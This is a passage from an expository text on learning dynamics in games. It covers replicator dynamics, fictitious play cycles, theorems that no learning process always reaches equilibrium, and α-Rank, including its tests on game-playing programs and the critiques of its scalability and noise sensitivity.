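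Large populations also settle at equilibrium in contractive games, where strategies tend to become less attractive as more people adopt them. *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (Kara and Martins, 2021) gives an example in which machine owners choose a supplier each time a part breaks, and popular suppliers charge more. Owners of unreliable parts choose more often, so the usual convergence results might not hold. Kara and Martins give conditions on how often people reconsider under which the population still approaches equilibrium from any starting point. The owners need to know only the current payoff of each option.

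### Circling the equilibrium

In the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game, a population that follows the replicator equation never settles unless it starts at the equilibrium. Suppose it starts with equal thirds. Scissors is losing, so Rock and Paper spread. Paper then displaces Rock, Scissors slowly displaces Paper, and Rock returns to displace Scissors. The quantity L from the previous section stays constant, which determines how far each share swings:

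| | Lowest share | Highest share | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.03% | 37% | 6.25% |
| Paper | 27% | 90% | 62.5% |
| Scissors | 7% | 67% | 31.25% |

The averages are exactly the equilibrium probabilities. To see why, write r, p and s for the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. The population's average payoff is always zero, so the replicator equation for Rock is

d(log r)/dt = s − 0.5p.

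Averaging both sides from time 0 to time T gives

[log r(T) − log r(0)] / T = s̄ − 0.5p̄,

where s̄ and p̄ are the average shares over that period. Since L is constant, no share can approach zero, so log r stays within fixed limits and the left side shrinks to nothing as T grows. In the long run, then, s̄ = 0.5p̄. The same steps for Paper and Scissors give s̄ = 5r̄ and p̄ = 10r̄. These are the equations that we solved to find the equilibrium.

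An observer who sees only the long-run totals can't distinguish this population from one at equilibrium. But when Scissors is at its peak, a newcomer who knows the current shares can earn about 0.52 a round on average by throwing Rock, whereas she would average zero against a population at equilibrium. An observer could also detect the cycle from records of individual matches, because two people who meet when one throw is common are likely to draw, which makes draws more frequent than the equilibrium implies.

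The cycle depends on both the payoffs and how people revise their strategies. A zero-sum game like this one is only just contractive. If people compared their own payoff directly with the payoffs of the other throws, as in the Smith dynamic, the same population would settle at the equilibrium.

Real people seem to cycle. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found persistent cycles in groups of randomly matched people. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* varied the payoffs. Groups of twelve played 100 rounds in which a draw was worth 1, a loss 0, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the version. In all three versions, the equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time, but evolutionary models predict that the population will move away from it when a win is worth less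 than 2. As predicted, the groups strayed far from equal thirds more often when a win was worth 1.1.

### Cycles without an equilibrium average

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that even the average can fail to settle. In his game, Rowena and Colin each choose 1, 2 or 3. Rowena earns 1 if the numbers match. Colin earns 1 if his number is the next one after hers, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are zero. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number a third of the time, which earns them 1/3 each.

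Suppose they use fictitious play and both start with 1. Colin sees that Rowena favours 1 and switches to 2. Rowena keeps choosing 1 until Colin's 2s outnumber his 1s, and then she switches to 2 as well. Once her 2s outnumber her 1s, Colin moves on to 3, and so on round the cycle. Before each switch, the new choices have to outweigh a longer record of past play, so the spells between switches grow, eventually by a factor of about 1.47 each time. Each spell then makes up about 32% of all the rounds played by the time it ends, so the overall frequencies never converge.

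Without reaching equilibrium, the players earn more together than they would in it. One of them wins every round, so their combined payoff is 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium. As a description of people, though, the example is far-fetched, because Rowena would have to lose thousands of rounds in a row without noticing that Colin has changed his number.

Other learning rules produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the path becomes unpredictable in practice. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos in 2002 in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors for two players who learn from reinforcement. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* reports that whether the path was simple or complex depended on where the players began. Their zero-sum game still had regular averages, and *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in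 population games* explains that the chaos did not lower the players' average payoffs. In that paper's model, even people with closely aligned interests fail to converge when they all adjust in steps that are too large. They keep miscoordinating and earn less on average than they would in equilibrium.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied how common this is in games with random payoffs and very many available moves. The range of learning parameters for which play settles shrank to nothing as the number of players grew. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* gives a more encouraging result for games with many players and relatively few moves each. Most such games that have a pure equilibrium satisfy Young's condition, so players who adjust with some randomness will find one. The two results concern different games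 and different ways of learning, and neither measures how often the games people play resemble random ones.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

When a learning rule fails to reach equilibrium, the fault could lie with that particular rule, but in 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a result about a whole class of rules. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on how everyone is playing and on her own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds only to current behaviour leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

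Suppose that in matching pennies Colin plays the mixture that makes Rowena indifferent between heads and tails. They are in equilibrium only if her mixture also makes him indifferent, which depends on his payoffs. Her rule for adjusting her mixture doesn't depend on his payoffs, so if it leaves her mixture unchanged at every equilibrium, it must also leave a wrong mixture unchanged. She corrects the error only after Colin changes his mixture and she reacts. With two players, this delay tends to make play circle the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell found three-player games in which it drives play away from the equilibrium.

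Uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's moves don't depend on the other players' payoffs, can also fail to reach pure equilibria. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* considers uncoupled rules in which the next move depends only on the current strategy profile. With four or more players, or three who have at least three strategies each, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, even if the rule allows random moves. A player who is already making a best response has to stay where she is, because the others may be making best responses too, in which case the profile is an equilibrium. But in some games, play can leave a cycle only if a player who is making a best response moves.

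Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call uncoupledness a strong assumption. It excludes many conceivable processes, but it seems mild for a theory of how people actually adjust. A shopkeeper, for example, can see her rival's prices but usually has only a rough idea of his costs.

### Rational players who can't predict each other

More sophisticated players might do better. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young imagine two people, A and B, who play matching pennies every day for treats. B buys A an ice cream if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

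Suppose A predicts that B will probably show tails tomorrow. A wants to match, so she will show tails for certain. If B is good at predicting, he foresees this and shows heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when she expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. In Foster and Young's example, B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if his four payoffs make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. If the payoffs are random draws from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero.

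This version of the argument, introduced by James Jordan in 1993, assumes that players care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend the conclusion to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn. In some games, at least one player's predictions continue to be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, no matter how long the game lasts, and play doesn't approach equilibrium. Foster and Young add that someone who tracks only the players' average behaviour may still see equilibrium frequencies.

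Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 1993. They considered players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies for the whole repeated game and update them rationally. If those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, then the players learn to predict each other and their play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. They need not play an equilibrium of the single round. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, patient players might cooperate steadily.

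John Nachbar objected that the condition is hard to meet. Suppose each penny player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Her best response is nearly always to show heads for certain or tails for certain, and it changes as she learns. So neither player uses the kind of strategy that the other considers possible, and the grain of truth is missing even though both started with an open mind about the probability. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is sound, but like Aumann and Brandenburger's requirement that players know each other's conjectures, its condition assumes that the players' expectations are already compatible.

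### A theorem about every continuous process

Milionis and colleagues drop the assumption that players ignore each other's payoffs. They allow any deterministic process that never leaves a Nash equilibrium and whose next position depends continuously on its current one. For some games, no such process converges to equilibrium in their sense.

Their proof uses this game, with the row player's payoff first:

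| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top-Left is an equilibrium in which the column player is indifferent between Left and Right, so she can gradually shift play to Top-Right without leaving equilibrium. The row player can then shift play from Top-Right to Middle-Right. Similar shifts take the players through Middle-Centre, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Left and back to Top-Left. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop of six straight segments.

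Now suppose that some process carries every starting point to the loop. Milionis and colleagues take convergence to mean that there is a Lyapunov function, a continuous quantity that falls whenever the players are out of equilibrium and is constant on the loop. The process would then squeeze the whole space of mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop. But that space is solid, like a ball, whereas the tube has a hole through the middle. A continuous process that never moves points out of the tube can't create that hole, so no such process exists.

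Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently suggested a process that seems to contradict the theorem. It takes place on a disc whose rim consists of equilibria. Every point inside moves straight up, slowing as it nears the rim, and so approaches an equilibrium. But a point that starts just above the bottom of the rim crosses the entire disc, so the equilibria at the bottom are unstable, and no Lyapunov function can be constant on the rim. The theorem excludes only convergence that is robust to such small disturbances, and leaves open the weaker kind in which every point approaches some equilibrium.

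The game is also unusual because its loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a process that converges by picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. They also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, where it covers games with slightly altered payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, found that this extension holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The 2023 extension, however, requires players to stop at every approximate equilibrium, including those where they could still gain a little by moving.

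A process that heads straight for an equilibrium is hardly learning, since the players would have to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues try to exclude such processes by requiring that players can compute each step quickly. They show that there is a fast way to find any equilibrium on a given line. If players could quickly compute the direction straight to an equilibrium in every game, they could therefore find the equilibrium quickly too. That problem is PPAD-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that it has a fast solution. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a fast way to compute the steps of any process that always reaches equilibrium would also give a fast way to solve this problem.

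The conjecture remains unproven. A process with easy steps might take an enormous number of them, so its existence wouldn't immediately provide a fast way to find equilibria. Biggar and colleagues proved a related result for processes that come with an easily computed Lyapunov function, under a stronger but still widely held assumption about complexity. They also argue that the usual method, which treats the process as a black box that returns directions, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture. As of 2026, no known process has easy steps and is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, and nobody has shown that one is impossible.

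### What players can learn to do

In every game, players can achieve a more modest goal than equilibrium by driving their average regret per round to zero. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned so far by playing the single best strategy in every round, given what the others did. Several simple rules achieve the goal whatever the others do, without requiring her to know anyone else's payoffs. One is multiplicative weights, the discrete-time counterpart of the replicator equation, with steps that shrink over time.

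Let q(s) be the share of rounds in which the players used the profile s. If nobody has any regret on average, then for every player i and every fixed strategy a,

Σ q(s) uᵢ(s) ≥ Σ q(s) uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ).

This is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying the mediator's recommendation after hearing it. The coarse version requires only that no player gains by committing to one strategy before hearing the recommendation.

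If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have no regret, their average strategies form an equilibrium. The row player has earned, on average, at least as much as her best fixed strategy would have earned against the column player's average strategy, and that is at least the value of the game. By the same reasoning, the column player has kept her average payoff to at most that value. Her average payoff therefore equals the value, and both players' average strategies guarantee it.

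In other games the condition can be very weak, and it can be weak even in a zero-sum game if we look at the moves themselves. Two people playing ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors might always make the same throw as each other and use each throw a third of the time. Neither has any regret, since any fixed throw would also have broken even. But a player who knew that her next throw would match her opponent's could win every round by switching to the throw that beats it, so this isn't a correlated equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues (2022) object that studying averages fails to capture how play changes from round to round.

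Players can find equilibria themselves by searching at random. Suppose each player keeps her strategy if it is close to a best response and otherwise tries a random one. Strategies stop changing only when every player is close to a best response, which is an approximate equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled rules with a random element can reach equilibrium in this way. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it covers only deterministic processes. The drawback is that the search can take a long time. If ten players each have a one in ten chance of landing on the right strategy, and all have to do so at once, they will need about ten billion attempts.

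Algorithm designers have found much faster methods for two-player zero-sum games. R-NaD pulls the current strategy towards a reference strategy. In the lopsided game, that pull would turn the circle into an inward spiral. The spiral ends slightly off the equilibrium, so the algorithm moves the reference to that point and repeats. Optimistic algorithms use the last two periods of play to anticipate the opponent's next adjustment. In both cases the current strategy converges, not just the average. These methods serve Shoham and colleagues' computational agenda rather than their descriptive one.

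### The forecast that remains

Nash equilibrium is a reasonable forecast of where play will end up in potential games and dominance-solvable games, provided that players adjust in small steps or take turns. In two-player zero-sum games, it predicts the long-run average play of no-regret learners, and of the population in the lopsided game, but play in the next round may be quite different. In other games, it describes play only once play has settled. To tell whether play will settle, we have to look at the particular game and how people revise their strategies in it.

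## Markov-Conley chains and α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed treating the long-run behavior of a learning process as the solution of a game, even if the process never reaches an equilibrium. They saw the failure of learning processes to converge as a limitation of Nash equilibrium, and looked for a concept that covers cycles as well as resting points. They call their approach "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because it identifies the strategies that keep recurring in the long run and doesn't tell a player which one to use.

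### The response graph

Markov-Conley chains are defined using a diagram called the response graph. The graph has a dot for every pure strategy profile and an arrow from one profile to another wherever a single player can make the switch without lowering her own payoff. If the switch leaves her payoff unchanged, arrows run both ways. For example, consider a stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 2. When one hunter goes after the stag and the other after a hare, either could gain by switching. Each of these mismatched profiles therefore has an arrow to "both hunt stag" and another to "both hunt hare", and no arrows leave those two profiles.

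A sink component is a set of profiles that all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. The stag hunt has two, each a single profile. A sink component with only one profile is always a strict equilibrium, since any switch would lower the payoff of the player who made it. Every finite game has at least one sink component, because someone who keeps following arrows must eventually enter a set she can't leave. A computer can quickly find all of a game's sink components from its payoff table. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005 under the name "sink equilibria".

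Sink components can also be cycles. Suppose we change Shapley's game so that both players lose 1 whenever neither of them wins. Either player can gain by leaving the three profiles where nobody wins, and no arrow leads back to them. The other six profiles form a single sink component. From (1, 1), Colin switches to 2, Rowena follows him to 2, Colin moves on to 3, and so on until play returns to (1, 1).

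A Markov-Conley chain is a random walk on one sink component. At each step, the walk stays put or follows an arrow. It is equally likely to take any arrow that raises a payoff, and less likely to take one that leaves the payoff unchanged. In the modified Shapley game, the walk spends a sixth of its time on each of the component's six profiles. If both players instead chose their numbers at random, as they do in equilibrium, they would spend a third of their time on the profiles where both lose.

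### Conley's theorem in plain words

The second half of the name comes from the mathematician Charles Conley, whose 1978 theorem concerns continuous, deterministic processes in a closed and bounded space. One example is the movement of populations through their possible mixtures under the replicator equation. Omidshafiei and colleagues explain the central idea by imagining that Alice simulates such a process on a computer that makes a small rounding error at every step, and that Bob secretly chooses the errors. If Bob can always bring the simulation back to where it started, however small the errors have to be, that starting point is chain recurrent. Two points belong to the same chain component if Bob can steer the simulation from each to the other.

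Under the replicator equation, two populations playing matching pennies circle the equilibrium, and the small errors that chain recurrence allows can move them from one orbit to the next. The whole space is therefore one chain component. A coordination game such as the stag hunt has five chain components: the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium.

Conley proved that every point outside the chain components drifts towards them, and that some Lyapunov function always falls along the way and stays constant on each component. Milionis and colleagues showed that for some games no process can have such a function for the set of Nash equilibria. Conley's theorem avoids this obstacle because the chain components depend on the process. Omidshafiei and colleagues compare the result to a potential game, with chain recurrent points in place of equilibria. But the theorem can't rule out much,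 because it holds for every process. For matching pennies, it implies only that any mixture may recur.

Chain components can be very hard to locate, and a tiny nudge can make the process leave some of them. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore focus on stable components, to which the process returns after a nudge, and use sink components as a proxy for them. They prove that under the replicator equation, every stable chain component that is also a final destination contains at least one sink component.

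The proof relies on the fact that the replicator equation, after a suitable change of speed, doesn't compress volumes in the interior of the space, where every strategy is in use. It therefore can't squeeze a whole neighbourhood into a smaller set there, so a stable set must touch the edge of the space, where some strategy is unused. The same argument applies on that edge, and repeating it shows that the stable set contains a pure profile. A small change to that profile can introduce any strategy that earns more, and that strategy will then take over. The stable set must therefore include every profile the arrows lead to from there, and so at least one sink component.

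### How α-Rank works

α-Rank turns this concept into a score for each agent. It starts with the agents' meta-game table. In their survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald stress that such a table is only a model. It usually covers a small selection of the possible strategies, and its payoffs come from a limited number of noisy matches. The agents that α-Rank identifies as survivors have survived only against the others in the table.

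α-Rank assigns a population of m individuals to each player's position in the game, as Nash did in his mass-action interpretation. In a symmetric two-player game, one population is enough. All the individuals in a population use the same agent until one happens to switch, which is called a mutation. Mutations are so rare that the new agent either takes over its population or dies out before another mutation occurs anywhere. Between mutations, the state of the whole system is therefore a pure strategy profile, with one agent for each population.

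While two agents share a population, individuals sometimes copy one another. Suppose someone using agent σ, with payoff f(σ), meets someone using agent τ, with payoff f(τ). She copies τ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(α[f(σ) − f(τ)])).

This is called the Fermi rule. The number α, which gives the method its name, measures the strength of selection. If α is zero, she copies the other agent with probability one half, whatever the payoffs are. If α is very large, she almost always copies a better agent and almost never copies a worse one.

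Now suppose a single mutant uses τ and the other m − 1 individuals use σ. Let d = f(τ) − f(σ) be the mutant's advantage. Under the Fermi rule, the probability that the number of mutants falls by one, divided by the probability that it rises by one, is always e^(−αd). The chance that the mutant's agent takes over the whole population, called the fixation probability, is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd) + e^(−2αd) + … + e^(−(m−1)αd)) = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)).

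If d is zero, ρ is 1/m, because each individual's agent is equally likely to end up with the whole population.

The fixation probabilities determine how the system moves between profiles. Each step begins with one mutation, which is equally likely to be any of the available switches. If there are η⁻¹ of these, the probability of moving from one profile to another that differs in a single agent is ηρ, and otherwise the system stays where it is. These probabilities fill a table C called the transition matrix. Every mutation has some chance of taking over, however small, so the system can eventually get from any profile to any other. It therefore has a unique stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run share of time spent on each profile and satisfies

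πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢCᵢⱼ.

These shares are the scores. Finally, α-Rank repeats the calculation with larger and larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors with a population of 50

We can work this out for the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game, with one population of 50 and α = 1. In the one-population version, d is the mutant's payoff against a resident minus the resident's payoff against the mutant. In a zero-sum game, this difference is twice the mutant's payoff, so a Paper mutant among Rock-throwers has an advantage of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

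| Population throws | Beaten by | Mutant's advantage d | Chance of takeover ρ | Average mutations until takeover | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 1 | 0.632 | 3.2 | 19% |
| Paper | Scissors | 0.2 | 0.181 | 11.0 | 67% |
| Scissors | Rock | 2 | 0.865 | 2.3 | 14% |

Half of all mutations are to the losing throw and almost never succeed, so the average wait is 2/ρ mutations. The population cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back, and each throw's share is its wait divided by the total of 16.5.

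Paper also has the highest probability in the Nash equilibrium, but for a different reason. It lasts longest here because Scissors wins only 0.1 against it, whereas its equilibrium probability is high because the stake between Rock and Scissors is large. Scissors has a higher equilibrium probability than Rock (31% compared with 6%), but it gets the lowest share here because Rock displaces it quickly.

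The shares depend heavily on α:

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.1% | 73.0% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When α is near zero, payoffs hardly matter and any mutant has about a 1 in 50 chance of taking over. When α is very large, a mutant with any advantage takes over almost every time, because e^(−αd) is close to zero whenever d is positive. Only the order of the payoffs then matters, not their sizes. Scissors' win of 0.1 over Paper has the same effect as Rock's win of 1 over Scissors, so the population leaves all three throws equally quickly.

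α-Rank's final answer for this game is therefore a tie. Omidshafiei and colleagues interpret it to mean that a rare mutant can completely displace a population playing any of the three throws, again and again. The tie is not a recommended mixture. A player who threw each a third of the time would lose about 0.17 a round to someone who always threw Rock. It is also not the only description of evolution in this game, since a population that follows the replicator equation averages the equilibrium shares over time. Both models favour successful strategies, but they differ in how common mutations are and how strongly people respond to payoffs, and that is enough to change Paper's long-run share from 62.5% to 33.3%.

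### When there is more than one sink component

In the stag hunt, a walk along the arrows reaches stag or hare and stays there, so its long-run behaviour depends on where it begins. To avoid this, Omidshafiei and colleagues keep α large but finite, so that losing mutations occasionally succeed. They say their rankings therefore "involve no equilibrium selection issues". The ranking is unique, but the assumptions about such mistakes now determine which equilibrium ranks first.

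Suppose each hunter has a population of 50 and α is 1. By the formula for ρ, a switch that raises the payoff by d is e^(49d) times as likely to succeed as the switch back. To get from stag to hare, one population has to switch at a loss of 1, and the other then gains 2 by switching. The net gain is 1, so the system spends e^49, or about 2 × 10²¹, times as long on hare as on stag, and hare's score is essentially 1.

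Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, mention another way to run α-Rank: take the limit of infinite α, then perturb it slightly. If the perturbation gives every switch to a lower-payoff strategy the same tiny chance of success, the system is as likely to leave hare as to leave stag, and each gets a score of one half. Bergin and Lipman made the same point about mistake rates in earlier models. The time scale is a problem here too. With α at 1, an average of about 3 × 10²¹ mutations would fail before one dislodged either population from hunting stag.

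### The original tests

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried α-Rank on several sets of game-playing programs dating from 2016 to 2019. Among the seven AlphaGo variants, the one that combined playouts, a value network and a policy network got a score of 1 and the others got 0. Any sensible method would give the same result, because a variant that no other can displace is also the only equilibrium of the payoff table. The benefit of α-Rank here was convenience, since an earlier evolutionary method showed only three agents per diagram and would have required inspecting 35 diagrams.

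A larger test ranked 56 snapshots taken during the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. The last snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, and one from 93.9% of the way through training came second with 0.22. But training time didn't fully determine the order, since a snapshot from 86.4% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

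For comparison, Omidshafiei and colleagues computed the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium of the same table, the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible. At each stage of training, both methods gave weight only to recent snapshots, though they ranked some of them differently. Under both methods, an older snapshot sometimes lost its weight and later regained it as new opponents arrived.

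The ten agents in the third test controlled simulated soccer players in teams of two. Six survived in the limit of large α, with scores from 0.04 to 0.42. The top three were those an earlier study had identified as the strongest. The results contained many cycles, in which agent A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Ratings that give each player a single number for strength can't represent such cycles.

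The experiments also covered Kuhn poker with more than two players, using agents from successive rounds of training. The profile in which every player used the most recent agent ranked second of 64 profiles in the three-player game and fifth of 256 in the four-player game.

These tests show that α-Rank can handle tables of various shapes and gives believable rankings, but not that it predicts what would happen to a real population of programs. Omidshafiei and colleagues calculated the long-run shares from win rates and didn't observe programs competing and being copied over time. Where α-Rank and the equilibrium differed on a chess snapshot, the data could not show which was right.

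### Noisy results

If only the order of payoffs matters, a small measurement error can have a large effect. Suppose Rock, Paper and Scissors are three programs, and Scissors' advantage of 0.1 over Paper comes from winning 55% of their matches. After 100 matches, Paper has about a 13% chance of being ahead. Paper would then appear to beat both rivals, and its α-Rank score would rise from one third to 1.

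Rowland and colleagues worked out how many matches are enough to avoid such errors. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, and any switch by one player changes her payoff by at least Δ. To get every arrow right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to play each profile more than

8M² log(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

times, where K is the number of players and |S| the number of profiles. With ten agents in a two-player game, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a 10% risk of error, a smallest gap of 0.1 requires about 6,600 matches for each pairing. A smallest gap of 0.01 requires about 660,000. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and fewer matches may do in practice. With finite α, the soccer and poker tables needed around 1,000 matches per profile for reasonably accurate scores.

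Evaluators can also choose matches more carefully. Rowland and colleagues propose ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm that keeps playing matches where the direction of an arrow is still in doubt and stops once the confidence intervals no longer overlap. In their random test games, a version with looser intervals needed about a tenth as many matches as the others and still got few arrows wrong. The soccer table was harder because it required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions used all 100,000 matches they were allowed. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no such procedure is guaranteed to stop.

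Rowland and colleagues also show how to compute the highest and lowest score an agent could have given the remaining uncertainty about payoffs. A published ranking should include this range, since a single doubtful arrow can determine whether an agent is the sole survivor or one of several tied agents.

### The dispute over scale

The original paper says that α-Rank "scales tractably in the number of agents", because its running time is polynomial in the number of pure strategy profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *αᵅ-Rank*, objected that the number of profiles is itself exponential in the number of players. If N players each choose among k agents, there are k^N profiles. They say the travelling salesman problem would also be easy by that standard if its input were a list of every possible route.

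According to Yang and colleagues, the original researchers replied in discussion that they meant the input to be the full payoff table. If so, both sides are right. α-Rank takes polynomial time in the size of the table, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium from the same table is PPAD-complete. But both methods require filling in the table first. Evaluating 56 chess programs in a two-player game takes little computation because the single-population version of α-Rank has only 56 states. A game for ten players, each choosing among five agents, has almost ten million profiles, and each would need its own set of matches.

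Some of the criticism of α-Rank is overstated. Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile from a list of players and agents is NP-hard, but they argue only that checking an answer seems to take exponential time. To prove the conjecture, they would need to show that a fast method for this problem would also solve known NP-hard problems. They also say that building the transition matrix for 20 players with eight agents each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their own operation count and hardware prices give about $72,000. With the same figures, the cost passes a trillion dollars at 28 players, so their broader point about exponential growth holds.

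αᵅ-Rank estimates the stationary distribution by sampling one profile at a time, so it doesn't have to store the whole matrix. It was about 1,000 times faster than the standard implementation on random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. An extended version starts with a few agents for each player and adds the best responses to the current top profile. In a simulation of five self-driving cars with five driving styles each, both versions found the profile known to be best, in which all five cars drove sensibly. However, the worst-case computation was still exponential, and nobody had proved that the extended version always converges.

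### Uncertain preferences

An analyst may not know what the players want. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) samples many games from a probability distribution over the players' preferences, finds the α-Rank shares for each, and averages them. In the stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 2 and a hare 1, a hunter who leaves either equilibrium alone loses 1, so α-Rank gives each equilibrium a share of one half. If one hunter dislikes venison, hunting hare dominates for her and "both hunt hare" gets a share of 1. If we think there is a 40% chance that she dislikes it, the average share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 for hare and 0.3 for stag.

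*α-Rank-Collections* describes such an average as the best predictor of the outcome, but only if α-Rank predicts correctly when the preferences are known. Averaging does not correct errors in α-Rank itself. Researchers have continued to extend α-Rank. For example, *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to combinations of policies in games that unfold over time.

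### Do sink components match the attractors?

α-Rank's claim to describe long-run behaviour depends largely on how well sink components stand in for the destinations of the replicator equation. We can make these precise as attractors. An attractor is a set to which the process returns from every nearby point, and which contains no smaller set with the same property.

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, conjectured that attractors and sink components match one to one, so that each attractor contains exactly one sink component and each sink component lies in an attractor. They also conjectured, more strongly, that the graph's arrows determine each attractor exactly, as the set of all mixtures that only produce profiles in its sink component. If that were true, the response graph alone would determine the long-run outcome of the replicator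 equation.

*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows that both conjectures are false. Christos Papadimitriou also co-created α-Rank. Part of the paper's three-player counterexample amounts to a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and everyone gets 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even.

From "all tails", any player gains by switching to heads. Once one has done so, everybody has 1 and any further switch by a single player loses it. No path of arrows therefore leads from "all tails" to "all heads", even though "all heads" also pays everyone 1. But suppose that in all three populations the same share w shows heads. Under the replicator equation,

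dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right side is never negative, so w rises from near 0 towards one half, where it stops. A tiny nudge past one half sends it on to 1. An attractor must contain every point the process can reach from nearby points with such nudges, so any attractor that contains "all tails" also contains "all heads". Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this game in a larger one, where "all tails" belongs to one sink component and "all heads" to another, so a single attractor has to contain both. With more work, they also find a two-player counterexample.

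The counterexample depends on the populations' shares of heads being balanced. If one population starts with even a slightly larger share than the other two, it alone goes to heads and the others return to tails, a profile that an arrow does lead to. Biggar and Papadimitriou acknowledge that the definition of an attractor can be too demanding, because it requires every nearby path to return. Their result shows that the graph and the attractors don't always match exactly, but not that the graph is usually misleading about where populations go.

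A weaker relationship still holds, in that every attractor contains at least one sink component. The number of attractors is therefore finite and no greater than the number of sink components. This result follows from the volume argument and also holds for a broad range of variants of the replicator equation.

In two-player games, the stronger conjecture also holds under a condition that Biggar and Papadimitriou call pseudoconvexity. It applies whenever two strategies for each player produce four profiles of which exactly three belong to the sink component. The two players' gains from leaving the profile diagonally opposite the excluded one, counting losses as negative, must then add up to at most zero. The modified Shapley game satisfies this condition because one player would gain 1 by leaving and the other would lose 1, so its cycle of six profiles does describe where the replicator equation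 leads from nearby. Every two-player zero-sum game also satisfies it, though the result may be uninformative. For example, if the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game has a separate population for each player, all nine profiles form one sink component, and the attractor is the entire space.

Pseudoconvexity depends on how much the players gain or lose, and α-Rank discards this information in the limit of large α. Two games can have the same arrows and the same α-Rank scores while the sink component is an attractor in one and not in the other. We therefore need the original payoffs to determine whether the scores describe long-run behavior under the replicator equation.

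The graph can also keep strategies that the replicator equation eliminates. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an example with a dominated strategy, and a variant of matching pennies gives another. Rowena wins 1 from Colin if the pennies match and loses 1 if they don't. Colin has a third strategy, the twin, which works exactly like tails but always earns him 0.1 less. Tails strictly dominates the twin, so under the replicator equation the twin dies out whenever both are in use at the start. But if both populations are playing heads, a mutant twin does much better than heads and takes over Colin's population. All six profiles belong to one sink component, and for large α, α-Rank's process uses the twin about 11% of the time. The twin persists because Colin's population contains only one strategy between mutations, so the twin often spreads when nobody is playing tails.

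## Rating AI agents by equilibrium

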